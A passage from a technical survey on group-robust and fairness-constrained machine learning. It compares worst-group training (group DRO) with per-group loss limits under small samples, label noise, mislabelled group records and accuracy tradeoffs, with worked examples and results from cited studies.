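| Sentence pairs, usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
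| Sentence pairs, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Regularisation helped the worst group only in combination with group DRO. On the two image tasks, it made ordinary training much worse for that group, because a network that can no longer fit everything stops fitting the rare cases first. For the language model that classified the sentence pairs, the strong penalty did not work, but early stopping did. These networks date from before 2020, but later work has supported the general idea. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) tested random noise in the gradient steps as an alternative on five data sets, and found that worst-group accuracy was generally similar to or slightly better than with the penalty.

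A developer using per-group limits could also update the multipliers from data that the network does not train on, so that overfitting does not hide a broken limit. But the developer then has to split each group's data into two sets, and a small group may not have enough for even one.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy in the bird data was 15.4 points lower on new data than in training for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss before selecting the group with the largest loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. If C = 1, this adds 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.01 for a group of 10,000. The adjustment gives the small group more weight in training because its loss is expected to be larger on new cases.

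When a group has little data, its limit can be loosened or tightened to allow for sampling error. Agarwal and colleagues loosen the limits, by more for smaller groups, to avoid rejecting good models. High-confidence methods tighten the limits to avoid accepting models that truly break the original ones. For a group of 200 with a limit of 0.22 and a margin of 0.115, the first approach would accept an observed error of up to 0.335, and the second only up to 0.105. The developer's choice of which mistake to risk matters more for smaller groups because their margins are larger.

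How training uses the small group's examples matters too. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data but has a group weight of one half, and each training step uses 100 examples from the whole population. On average, only one example per step comes from the group, and training has to multiply its influence by 50 to match the group weight. About 37% of steps include nobody from the group. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues point out that this makes the updates for small groups very noisy, and instead draw examples in proportion to the group weights, which here would mean 50 from the group in every step. This steadies training but adds no information, because it reuses the same few people. Privacy protection makes the problem worse, because methods that hide whether any one person was in the data cap each person's influence. This also caps the influence of a group with few members, and larger groups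 can overwhelm an extremely small one.

The simplest remedy is to pool small groups. Merging five groups of 40 into one group of 200 more than halves the margin needed to certify that a limit is met. But the merged average can hide a badly served group, just as the overall average does. If a model has an error of 0.50 on 20 people and 0.17 on another 180, the pooled error is 0.203, which is within a limit of 0.22. Marchenko and Somov also tried coarser groups and found that they were not a general remedy.

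A milder form of pooling pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, small groups the most. Marchenko and Somov did this by adding imaginary examples with average results to each group. Suppose a model makes 8 mistakes on 20 people in a group, an error rate of 0.40, and the average group error rate is 0.20. With 80 imaginary examples, the group's estimate falls to 0.24. This is sensible if the high error rate was due to chance but harmful if the model really serves the group badly, and 20 people are too few to tell which is true.

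In their test on eight identities, a smoothed worst-group score of this kind gave more repeatable results than the plain minimum. When they split the test data in half, 87% to 89% of the differences between prompts that stood out in one half had the same sign in the other, compared with 60% for the minimum. But the smoothed score was more repeatable mainly because it measured average performance instead of the worst group's. It ranked the prompts almost exactly as the plain average did (correlation 0.96 to 0.99), and its correlation with the minimum was only 0.60 to 0.69.

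## What changes when a group's data are noisy or its members are mislabelled?

A larger sample reduces sampling error, but it does not solve three other problems. If one group's outcomes are harder to predict, that group has a high loss that no model can remove. If the records of outcomes contain mistakes, they make a good model look bad. If the records put people in the wrong group, they mix one group's loss with another's, so a badly served group can look well served.

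### When one group is harder to predict

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which every outcome in group 1 is 0.1, while each outcome in group 2 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The only two models available are f1, which always predicts 0.3, and f2, which always predicts 0.6. The best possible prediction for group 2 is 0.5, which still has a loss of 0.25, so 0.25 of group 2's loss is irreducible.

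| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Average with equal weights | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.165 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| f2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.255 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-group objective selects f2, which has a loss 0.03 lower than f1's on group 2 but raises group 1's loss from 0.04 to 0.25. Group 2 has the larger loss under both models, mostly because of noise, so group 1's loss does not affect the choice. A model's regret on a group is its loss minus the lowest loss that either model achieves on that group, which is 0.04 for group 1 and 0.26 for group 2. Minimising the largest regret selects f1.

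With a per-group bound, the result depends on the limit. Suppose the groups count equally and a single model must serve everybody. Both models meet a common limit of 0.30, so f1 is chosen for its lower average loss. A limit of 0.28 excludes f1 and leaves only f2, so a limit slightly too strict for the noisy group raises group 1's loss as much as the worst-group objective does. No model meets a limit of 0.25. Separate limits of 0.10 for group 1 and 0.30 for group 2 also select f1 and give group 1 a stronger guarantee, but setting them requires knowing that group 2 is harder to predict.

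One can also limit each group's regret. Agarwal and Zhang point out that invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and others proposed in 2019, can be interpreted as minimising average loss while keeping every group's regret within ε. In the example, ε = 0.03 gives loss limits of 0.07 and 0.29 and selects f1.

Choosing a model by its regret can also give a bad result. Agarwal and Zhang's counterexample has three models, shown here with a gap of 0.01 between Y and Z on group 1.

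| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Regret on group 1 | Regret on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Model Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model Z | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimising the largest regret selects Y, although Z is almost as good for group 1 and has less than half of Y's loss on group 2. The worst-group objective selects Z. Regret on group 1 is measured against X, which is perfect for that group but useless for group 2. Y and Z both do much worse than X on group 1, and Y is selected because its loss there is 0.01 lower than Z's. Agarwal and Zhang say that this can happen in practice when the best model for one group is very different from the best model for another, perhaps because of overfitting. A limit on regret works better if it is slightly loose. With a margin of 0.50 only Y qualifies, but with 0.51 both Y and Z do, and Z has the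 lower average loss.

Regret also has a statistical advantage, because noise that affects every model equally cancels out when models are compared. For squared loss and a convex family of models, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the largest regret approaches its best possible value at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. They also show that the largest loss cannot in general approach its best value faster than 1/√n.

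### Estimating the lowest achievable loss

To use regret, a developer has to estimate the lowest achievable loss for each group. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, do this for patients who have had different medical tests. Patients with the same set of tests form a group, and groups with less informative tests have a higher lowest loss. For each group, the method has four steps:

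1. Hold out one part of the group's training data.
2. On the rest, compare several types of model by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the remainder. Train the best type.
3. Measure that model's loss on the held-out part.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, average the losses, and subtract a margin for sampling error.

The result is the group's reference. Training then works as in group DRO, except that a group's weight grows with its loss minus its reference. The margin guards against a reference that is too high, which would understate the group's regret and give the group too little weight. Errors in the references can change the solution only if they differ between groups.

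They tested the method by predicting cardiovascular disease from health survey data on 17,005 US adults in three groups. In one experiment they gave each group its own features, chosen so that the references differed more (from 0.251 to 0.323). Their method's largest regret was then 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for four alternatives. With the original groups, whose references were closer together, group DRO on the features that all groups shared did slightly better (0.262 against 0.280). Their system also has a new way of sharing information between groups, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of using regret. They conclude from separate experiments that using regret helps when the groups' lowest losses differ and the data allow reliable estimates of them.

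The method did worse on heart disease records from 920 patients at four hospitals, when each hospital had separate features. The Swiss group had only 123 patients, and the margin cut its reference from 0.237 to 0.027, so nearly all of its loss counted as regret. The method's largest regret across the hospitals was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. Konti and colleagues give the unreliable references as a likely reason. In the earlier example, such a mistake can change the choice between f1 and f2. Any estimate of group 2's lowest loss above 0.08 still leads to f1, but a lower estimate leads to f2, which the worst-group objective also chooses.

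### Wrong outcome labels

Suppose that a share η of a group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. A model whose true error on the group is e then has a measured error of

η + (1 − 2η)e.

With 20% of the labels wrong, a perfect model appears to be wrong 20% of the time. The table applies the formula to the three-model example from the beginning, in which group A is 90% of people and group B is 10%. Only A's labels contain mistakes.

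| | Loss on B | True loss on A | Measured loss on A, 20% wrong | Measured loss on A, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Model 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.308 | 0.436 |

With correct labels, the worst-group objective selects model 3. With 20% of A's labels wrong, it selects model 2. With 40% wrong, it selects model 1, because A now appears to be the worst-off group under every model. B's loss is then 0.40, the same as in ordinary training. Errors in the majority's labels can therefore remove the protection that worst-group training is meant to give the minority.

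A common limit of 0.20 is infeasible on the same data because A's measured loss is always above it. A's multiplier keeps rising indefinitely, but B's also rises whenever B is over the limit. With 40% of A's labels wrong, the bounded regulator would choose model 2 about 95% of the time in the long run and model 1 otherwise, so B's expected loss would be about 0.21. A common limit of 0.45 is feasible but has no effect, because model 1 already meets it. Separate limits of 0.44 on A and 0.20 on B select model 2, so noise in A's labels doesn't require a looser limit on B.

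The figure of 0.44 comes from putting a true limit of 0.20 into the formula with η = 0.4. A developer who knows the noise rate can correct any limit in this way. For the worst-group objective, the developer can make the same correction by subtracting η from the group's measured loss and dividing by 1 − 2η, which is a shift and a rescaling of the kind described earlier. Using regret removes η, which is the same for every model, but the group's regret is still multiplied by 1 − 2η. With 40% of A's labels wrong, model 3's regret on A appears to be 0.026 instead of 0.13. Minimising the largest regret still selects model 2 here, as it did with correct labels, but in other cases the noisy group could receive too little weight.

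In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) showed that label noise in one group can make group DRO train on that group alone. They trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The same rule determined the correct label in every group, but they flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the larger groups. That group's loss stayed above the others', so group DRO trained only on it and left the 550 correctly labelled examples in the other two unused. Their own method instead favours the group whose training step most reduces the average of all the group losses. The worst group's logarithmic loss on new data was 0.35 with group DRO and 0.25 with their method. In a similar test with images of handwritten digits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with group DRO and 88.8% with their method. Group DRO's average accuracy in that test was only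 86.0%, so the noise in one group's labels hurt the other groups about as much as that group.

The effect of a per-group limit on the same data depends on where the limit is set. With 20% of the labels flipped, a model that does not memorise them does best by giving the correct label a probability of 0.8, for an average logarithmic loss of about 0.50 on the recorded labels. If the limit is 0.40, the noisy group's multiplier keeps rising, and as long as the other groups stay within the limit, the noisy group ends up with nearly all the weight, as it did in group DRO. Allowing the limit to be exceeded with a penalty would stop the rise. If the limit is above the loss that ordinary training gives the noisy group, its multiplier stays at zero and the correctly labelled groups keep their usual influence. A large network can also memorise the wrong labels and so meet either limit on the training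 data without being any more accurate on new cases.

Piratla and colleagues also compared group DRO with ordinary training on four larger benchmarks. Group DRO did worse in four of five evaluations, though mostly by no more than the typical variation between runs. In the fifth, on classifying toxic comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The benchmarks differ in many ways besides label noise, so these results do not show that noise was the cause.

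### Noise in every group

Label noise also does damage when its rate is the same in every group. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped training labels in two of the image data sets that Sagawa and colleagues used. The table gives worst-group accuracy for group DRO and Jo and colleagues' method, POTER.

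| Labels flipped | Birds, group DRO | Birds, POTER | Hair colour, group DRO | Hair colour, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 87.9% | 59.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 78.2% |

Part of the damage may occur because these data sets define groups by combining a label with another attribute. The bird data contain about 3,500 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. If the group depends on the recorded label, flipping 10% of the labels puts about 350 landbirds in the group of waterbirds on land, where they outnumber the real waterbirds by seven to one. Group DRO then gives a large weight to a group made up mostly of mislabelled landbirds.

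POTER weights training examples by their similarity to a small, correctly labelled reference set, drawn mainly from the minority groups, rather than by their loss. An example gets more weight if it resembles reference examples with the same label, so a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird gets little. Jo and colleagues also tried putting all the wrong labels in the minority groups. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, a rival method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours fell from 88.1% to 7.5% worst-group accuracy on the bird data. POTER still reached 78.3% at 60%, though with so many wrong labels it depended heavily on its reference set. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a group is missing from that set.

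*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that also relies on a small, carefully labelled set. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other labels were wrong, because the method gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero. The paper recommends that developers with a limited annotation budget spend more of it on the quality of the small set.

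There is less theory on this problem. The guarantee by Cao and colleagues for a single neuron, described earlier, holds even when the label errors are arbitrary. But it bounds the loss only by a multiple of the best neuron's largest group loss, which includes the noise. One group with very noisy labels therefore loosens the whole guarantee, as one very small group does.

### Training without group labels

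Some robust training methods use no group labels. They minimise the average loss over the share of individual cases with the highest losses, since a badly served group is likely to be among them. These methods are more vulnerable to wrong target labels than group DRO is, because they can put most of their weight on the mislabelled cases, while group DRO must give every member of a group the same weight.

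Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* that noisy data can harm robust training more than ordinary training. Using the COMPAS arrest records, they compared ordinary training with two robust methods that did not use group labels, and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, both robust methods had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training (68.2% and 67.3%, against 68.8%), and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then repeatedly removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss and retrained, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both robust methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly less accurate, but the robust methods became much less accurate and unstable again.

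Their remedy ignores a small share of the cases with the highest losses at each training step. It raised worst-group accuracy on the original COMPAS data to 69.1% and 69.2%. But a badly served group also has high losses, so the remedy can ignore its members too. In the hair-colour photographs, the smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data. Ignoring 0.5% of cases gave the best worst-group accuracy, and ignoring too many lowered it.

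*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows only groups with a simple description, such as photographs with a particular background, to receive extra weight. Randomly mislabelled cases have no simple feature in common, so the method cannot single them out. Weighting named groups gives much the same protection against scattered mistakes, but not against a whole group with noisier labels, the case Piratla and colleagues tested.

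### People recorded in the wrong group

Records of group membership can be wrong for many reasons. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, mention survey respondents who hide their religion or sexual orientation, outdated census data, software that guesses a person's race or sex from a photograph, and postcodes used in place of income.

They prove a limit on how much harm such mistakes can do. Suppose that a model meets a limit of γ_g on the recorded group g and that losses lie between 0 and 1. Let τ_g be the total variation distance between the true group and the recorded one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of cases. The true group's loss is then at most

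γ_g + τ_g.

If the recorded group is the same size as the true group, τ_g is at most the share of true members whom the records put elsewhere. Suppose B has 1,000 true members and the records list 1,000 people, 100 of whom are really from A. A model that makes 200 mistakes on the people listed meets a limit of 0.20. All 200 mistakes could be on the 900 real members of B, and the model could also be wrong about all 100 members whom the records missed. B's true loss would then be 0.30, exactly 0.10 over the limit. Random mistakes in the records do less harm. If the missing members of B are typical and the model's loss on A is 0.10, B's true loss is about 0.21.

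The equal-size condition matters a great deal. Suppose the three-model example has 9,000 people in A and 1,000 in B, and 10% of each group is mislabelled. The recorded group B then contains 900 real members of B and 900 members of A. It is nearly twice its true size, half of its members belong to A, and τ can be as high as 0.5.

| | True loss on B | Loss on recorded B | Highest possible true loss, given τ = 0.5 | Highest possible true loss, given who is in each recorded group |
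|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.725 | 0.505 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Model 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.424 |

Setting the same limit of 0.25 for every group selects model 2 when the records are correct, but with these records model 1 also seems to meet the limit. Model 1 has the lowest average loss, so a developer would choose it and tell group B that its loss is at most 0.25 when it is actually 0.40.

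Wang and colleagues propose two ways to make a limit hold for the true groups. One requires only an upper bound on τ_g and trains the model to meet the limit under every distribution of cases within that distance of the recorded group's data. For error rates, this amounts to tightening each limit by τ_g. The table's fourth column shows how cautious this can be, since no model could meet a limit below 0.65.

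The other method needs a small additional data set that contains both true and recorded groups, from which the developer estimates what share of each recorded group belongs to each true group. The limit must then hold under the least favourable assignment of people to true groups that matches those shares. In the table's last column, the worst assignment for model 1 attributes all 405 mistakes in recorded B to true members of B, and assumes that the model is wrong about all 100 true members of B recorded in A. That gives a loss of 0.505, well below the 0.725 from the first method. With a limit of 0.40, only model 2 passes.

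This second method also works when the recorded groups are of a different kind from the groups to be protected. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest using country of residence to protect groups defined by the language people speak at home. They prove that an ideal version of the algorithm comes close to the best solution, but this version needs an exact minimiser and returns a randomised model. In their experiments, they used a practical version based on gradient steps, which has no such proof.

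In two experiments, Wang and colleagues moved between 10% and 50% of people to a different group at random. One experiment used the Adult census records, with three racial groups, and required that no group's true positive rate fall too far below the overall rate. The other used 30,000 records of credit-card customers in Taiwan, with three groups based on education, and set requirements on both true and false positive rates. Both compared each group's rates with the overall rate instead of setting a fixed limit on loss.

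With correct group records, training met the requirements with almost no increase in error. The error rate on Adult was 14.6%, compared with 14.5% without any requirements, and on the credit data it was 18.0% either way. With wrong records and no correction, the models still met the requirements on the recorded groups, but increasingly violated them on the true groups as the share of wrong records grew. Their overall error rate hardly changed, so it didn't reveal these violations. Both robust methods met the requirements on the true groups on average at every noise level, but they had higher error rates, especially the method that uses only τ_g.

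The Adult experiment did not keep the group sizes fixed. About 86% of the people in that data set are white, so moving a random 10% of people between groups nearly doubles the recorded size of the smallest group. The simple rule for finding τ_g does not cover this case, so the first method's good results are evidence that it can work in practice, but the proof does not apply to them.

### What wrong records do to worst-group training

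The worst-group objective has the same weakness as the per-group bound because it compares the same mixed losses. With the mislabelled records in the last example, the largest recorded loss is 0.225 for model 1, 0.15 for model 2 and 0.18 for model 3. The objective therefore selects model 2 and gives a worst-group loss of 0.15, although B's true loss under that model is 0.20 and model 3 would reduce it to 0.18. During training, half of any extra weight on recorded B goes to members of A. The error here is smaller than under the limit of 0.25, because the objective selects the model whose largest mixed loss is lowest, while the limit allows any model whose mixed losses are below 0.25.

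*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) tested how wrong group records affect simpler methods that balance the groups, either by dropping examples from large groups or by giving more weight to small ones. A method that did not use group records was about as accurate on the worst group when the records were correct, and more accurate once more than 10% of them were wrong. The paper therefore advises developers who doubt their records to use a method that does not need them. Wrong records made little difference in data sets whose groups were already about the same size. This fits the example above, where the problem arose because members of a large group were recorded as members of a small one.

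Another approach is to treat group membership as uncertain. In 2023, Ghosal and Li proposed giving each case a probability of belonging to each group, so that a doubtful case counts partly towards several groups' losses.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which a group's training data do not represent the people the model will be used on. Its method replaces each group's loss with the highest loss over all distributions close to the group's data, then minimises the largest of these. At every step, the algorithm shifts each training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for moving it far. It then updates the group weights and the model as group DRO does.

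They tested this on Adult with six groups defined by race and income level. All levels of education were equally common in the training data, while the test data had the usual mix. Over ten trials, average worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the new method. The standard deviation between trials was about 4 points for group DRO and 6 points for the new method, so the 5-point gain is modest. The gap was larger in further tests that varied the share of highly educated people from 10% to 90%. In those tests, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was around 40% to 45%, and the new method's was 60% to 63%.

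A developer could put the same pessimistic loss into a per-group bound. The result would resemble the method in which Wang and colleagues tighten each limit by τ_g, but it would measure distance differently. Their measure allows any case to be replaced by any other, however different, while this one penalizes large changes to a case more than small ones. This measure therefore suits gradual changes in a group's makeup better than records that put people in the wrong group.

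## How much average performance does each give up?

Even with plentiful and accurate data, lowering one group's loss often raises another's. A developer who trains for the worst group accepts any rise in average loss that lowers the largest group loss, even slightly, while one who sets a limit can stop before further reductions raise average loss too much.

### The price of a tighter limit

In the three-model example with mixtures, the multiplier on B's limit is the amount average loss rises per unit of tightening: 0.125 between limits of 0.40 and 0.20, and 3.5 between 0.20 and 0.18. The first 0.20 reduction in B's loss therefore raises average loss by 0.025, and the last 0.02 raises it by another 0.07.

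The price is easier to picture in mistakes. Suppose the losses are error rates and there are 10,000 people, 1,000 of them in B.

| Change | Fewer mistakes on B | More mistakes on A | Extra mistakes on A for each one avoided on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 to model 2 | 200 | 450 | 2.25 |
| Model 2 to model 3 | 20 | 720 | 36 |

If a group has population share p and its limit has multiplier λ, avoiding one mistake in the group means making 1 + λ/p more mistakes elsewhere. For the same multiplier, that number is larger when the group is smaller.

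With mixtures, each equal tightening of the limit raises average loss by at least as much as the one before. An even mixture of the best models for two limits meets the limit halfway between them, and its average loss is halfway between theirs. The best model for the halfway limit does at least as well, so average loss is convex in the limit. Tightening therefore adds at least as much average loss per unit just before γ*, the lowest achievable worst-group loss, as it does anywhere else, and worst-group training always tightens the limit to γ*. Without mixtures, average loss rises in jumps, and a small change in the limit can raise it sharply at any point.

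The worst-group objective favors any reduction in the highest group loss, however small, no matter how much it raises the average loss. Suppose one model has losses of 0.01 on A and 0.18 on B, and another has 0.179 on both. The objective selects the second model, even though it makes 1,521 more mistakes on A and only one fewer on B.

If every person belongs to exactly one group, the worst-group solution raises average loss by at most γ* minus the lowest average loss any model achieves. No group's loss exceeds γ* under that solution, so the average can't either. In the three-model example, the limit is 0.18 − 0.085 = 0.095, and model 3 reaches it because both groups have a loss of exactly γ*.

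### The worst case for max-min allocation

Economists and operations researchers have studied the same cost in dividing scarce resources. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the term "price of fairness" in 2011 for the share of the highest possible total benefit that a planner gives up by choosing a fair allocation. For max-min allocation among n players, they proved that this share is at most

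1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

The bound is 11% for two players, 44% for five and 67% for ten. The proof assumes that the planner can mix allocations, and that each player would get the same maximum benefit if the planner cared only about that player. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) confirms that no smaller bound is possible under these assumptions.

Max-min allocation can reduce the total benefit by 44%, as in the example of a clinic with one machine and five groups of patients. One setting of the machine serves three groups at once, and the other two groups each need their own setting. If the clinic always uses the shared setting, three groups get a benefit of 1 and two get nothing, for a total of 3. Max-min allocation uses each of the three settings a third of the time, so every group gets 1/3 and the total falls to 5/3.

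The clinic could instead guarantee each group a benefit of 0.1. It would use each of the two special settings 10% of the time, and the total benefit would be 2.6, a loss of 13%. Each further 0.1 in the guarantee reduces the total by another 0.4, up to the maximum guarantee of 1/3. A lower guarantee still gives up less total benefit, but the first increases in the guarantee reduce the total as much as later ones do, whereas in the three-model example they reduced it less.

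The loss in total benefit can be larger when players have different maximum benefits. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that the loss is largest when one player has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones. Suppose two players want the same resource, which is worth 100 to one and 1 to the other. In this literature, max-min allocation measures each player's benefit relative to that player's own maximum, so it splits the resource evenly and the total falls from 100 to 50.5. Using raw benefits instead would give each player a benefit of about 0.99 and lose 98% of the total. Rescaling the groups' outcomes, as Han and colleagues do with relative improvement, can therefore greatly change the loss.

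These bounds describe worst cases, and fairness may reduce total utility far less in practice. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites a 2014 study by Dickerson and others in which the reduction was small in the standard model of kidney exchange. The bounds also weight every player equally, whereas average loss weights groups by size.

### Tradeoff curves on real data

Diana and colleagues measured this tradeoff on several data sets by training at a series of limits between γ* and the point where the limit has no effect. On the Communities and Crime data, they used linear regression to predict violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Under ordinary training, mainly Black communities had the highest error and mainly white communities had the lowest, with a mean squared error of 0.005. Worst-group training reduced the largest error to just under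 0.02. Three groups ended up with almost the same error, and the error for mainly white communities rose to slightly below theirs. The average error rose along a convex curve as the largest error fell.

The Marketing dataset covers 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank, grouped by job, and the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. Diana and colleagues trained on logarithmic loss and found the convex curve that theory predicts. The curve for classification error had a similar shape. This similarity matters because developers usually limit error rates but train on a smoother loss, and the two may not change together.

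On the COMPAS arrest records, the curve for false-positive rates starts well above the two limits mentioned earlier.

| | Largest group false-positive rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | about 0.37 | lowest |
| Limit of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Limit of zero | 0 | 0.44 |

Cutting the largest false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0 raises overall error by 0.05, a ratio of 1. Earlier cuts probably raise error much less per unit. In another experiment on the same records, Diana and colleagues kept every group's error at or below about 0.325, so the lowest overall error is unlikely to be much higher than that. If it is about 0.32, cutting the largest false-positive rate from 0.37 to 0.05 raises overall error by roughly 0.2 per unit.

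That other experiment also compared worst-group training with a method that equalises errors. The groups' errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 under worst-group training and were all between 0.38 and 0.39 under the equalising method, so every group did worse when errors were equalised. The Communities, Marketing and COMPAS figures were all measured on the training data, so they show what the models can fit but not how new people would fare.

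Hu, Wu and Smith (2022), in *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss*, tested per-group limits on new data. In federated learning, the data stay with many separate organisations or devices, and a central server combines the updates each one computes. They used photographs of celebrities (grouped by gender), employment records from the 50 US states (grouped by race), and COMPAS (grouped by gender). Tighter limits generally came with higher error rates. But on all three data sets, some models trained with limits had both a much smaller maximum group loss and higher accuracy than FedAvg, the standard federated method.

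A limit can only remove models from consideration, so it cannot lower the best achievable average loss. It can still improve accuracy on new data if ordinary training overfits or stops short of the best model. Part of the gain may also come from how Hu, Wu and Smith chose their settings. For the photographs, they had 8 penalty strengths and 7 limits, or 56 combinations. At each test error rate, they kept the combination with the smallest maximum group loss. Choosing among so many models by their test results favours those that did well on the test data by chance, and plain FedAvg has neither setting to tune.

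Enforcing the limits inside each organisation separately gave a worse tradeoff than enforcing them over all the data together. Groups can be distributed very differently across organisations, so a model that is fair within each one may not be fair overall.

FedMinMax, a worst-group method for federated learning, is a special case of Hu, Wu and Smith's framework. Setting the common limit to zero, fixing the sum of the multipliers at one and dropping average loss turns the framework into FedMinMax. Hu, Wu and Smith argue that these fixed settings leave the developer less room to trade accuracy against protection. Their experiment does not isolate this effect, because FedMinMax also does only one round of training between updates of the group weights.

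### When ordinary training costs the worst group nothing

The tradeoff disappears if one model can perform as well on each group as a separate model would. Suppose we add to the three-model example a model that recognises which group a person belongs to and applies model 1 to A and model 3 to B. Its losses are 0.05 on A and 0.18 on B, for an average of 0.063. Ordinary training selects it because it has the lowest average loss. Worst-group training cannot get the largest group loss below this model's 0.18, and if this model fails to meet a per-group limit, no other model could meet it either.

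Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, proved that this happens whenever two conditions hold:

1. The inputs reveal each person's group, and some available model can work it out from them.
2. The family of models is flexible enough to combine any two of its members, using one for some people and the other for the rest.

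Suppose, for contradiction, that ordinary training produced a model that was worse for some group than the best model for that group. The two conditions would allow us to switch to the better model for that group and keep the ordinary model for everybody else. This would lower the average loss, which contradicts the premise that ordinary training had already found the lowest average loss. So every group must already have its lowest achievable loss.

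Decision trees of unlimited depth satisfy the second condition, since the first branch can separate the groups. A large enough neural network approximately satisfies it. A linear model does not, because even with a person's group as an input, it can add a fixed amount to the prediction for each group but cannot weigh the other inputs differently for each group. This helps explain the tradeoff on the Communities data, where Diana and colleagues used a linear regression with the group as an input.

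Singh and colleagues also consider groups that the inputs only partly reveal. If a model can identify 70% of a group's members without including anyone else, ordinary training does as well on those 70% as the group's best model. The theorem does not cover the other 30%. The inputs need not reveal the group at all if they contain everything about it that is relevant to the outcome. This is the favourable case that Martinez and colleagues described earlier.

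To test the theorem in practice, Singh and colleagues compared ordinary training with Diana and colleagues' worst-group algorithm on 36 data sets, using five types of model that received each person's group as an input. Tests on new data gave clear statistical evidence that ordinary training's worst-group accuracy was less than one percentage point below the worst-group algorithm's for all five types, including logistic regression, which the theorem does not cover. When they compared logarithmic loss instead, the evidence that ordinary training was less than 0.01 worse was clear for random forests, neural networks and linear support vector classifiers, but not for logistic regression or decision trees.

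The worst-group algorithm sometimes did much worse than ordinary training, notably with neural networks. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because non-convex losses are hard to optimise. The result therefore partly reflects the algorithm, and a better one might have given the worst group a larger advantage.

The evidence that flexibility explains the match is weaker. On the training data, ordinary training came within the margin for decision trees with up to four or eight levels of branching, while the test was inconclusive for trees with up to two. But the evidence was stronger at four levels than at eight, and an inconclusive test does not show that worst-group training would have helped at two. The statistical tests also assume that the data sets are independent, but 24 of the 36 come from a single US census survey in four states and probably are not.

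The theorem concerns prediction losses on the training data and does not account for small samples or changes in the population. It does not apply to harms that conflict with accuracy, such as false positives on COMPAS. It also fails when groups depend on the label, because inputs that reveal the group would then also reveal the label. Singh and colleagues note that in earlier experiments by Martinez and colleagues, ordinary and worst-group training differed noticeably only on data sets with such groups. The bird photographs used by Sagawa and colleagues also have groups that depend on the label.

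### Patient records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found little benefit from worst-group training in medicine. They used data from 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals to predict death in hospital, stays of a week or more, and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted death using two intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They defined groups by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity.

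They compared ordinary training against separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing models by their worst-group results, and five versions of group DRO. They judged the models by loss, calibration error (how far predicted risks differ from actual ones), and AUC (the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not).

| Task | Where another method beat ordinary training |
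|---|---|
| Death in hospital, Stanford | A few groups, mostly in calibration |
| Long stay, Stanford | Overall calibration, with no improvement in loss |
| Readmission, Stanford | None |
| Death, two intensive-care databases | None |

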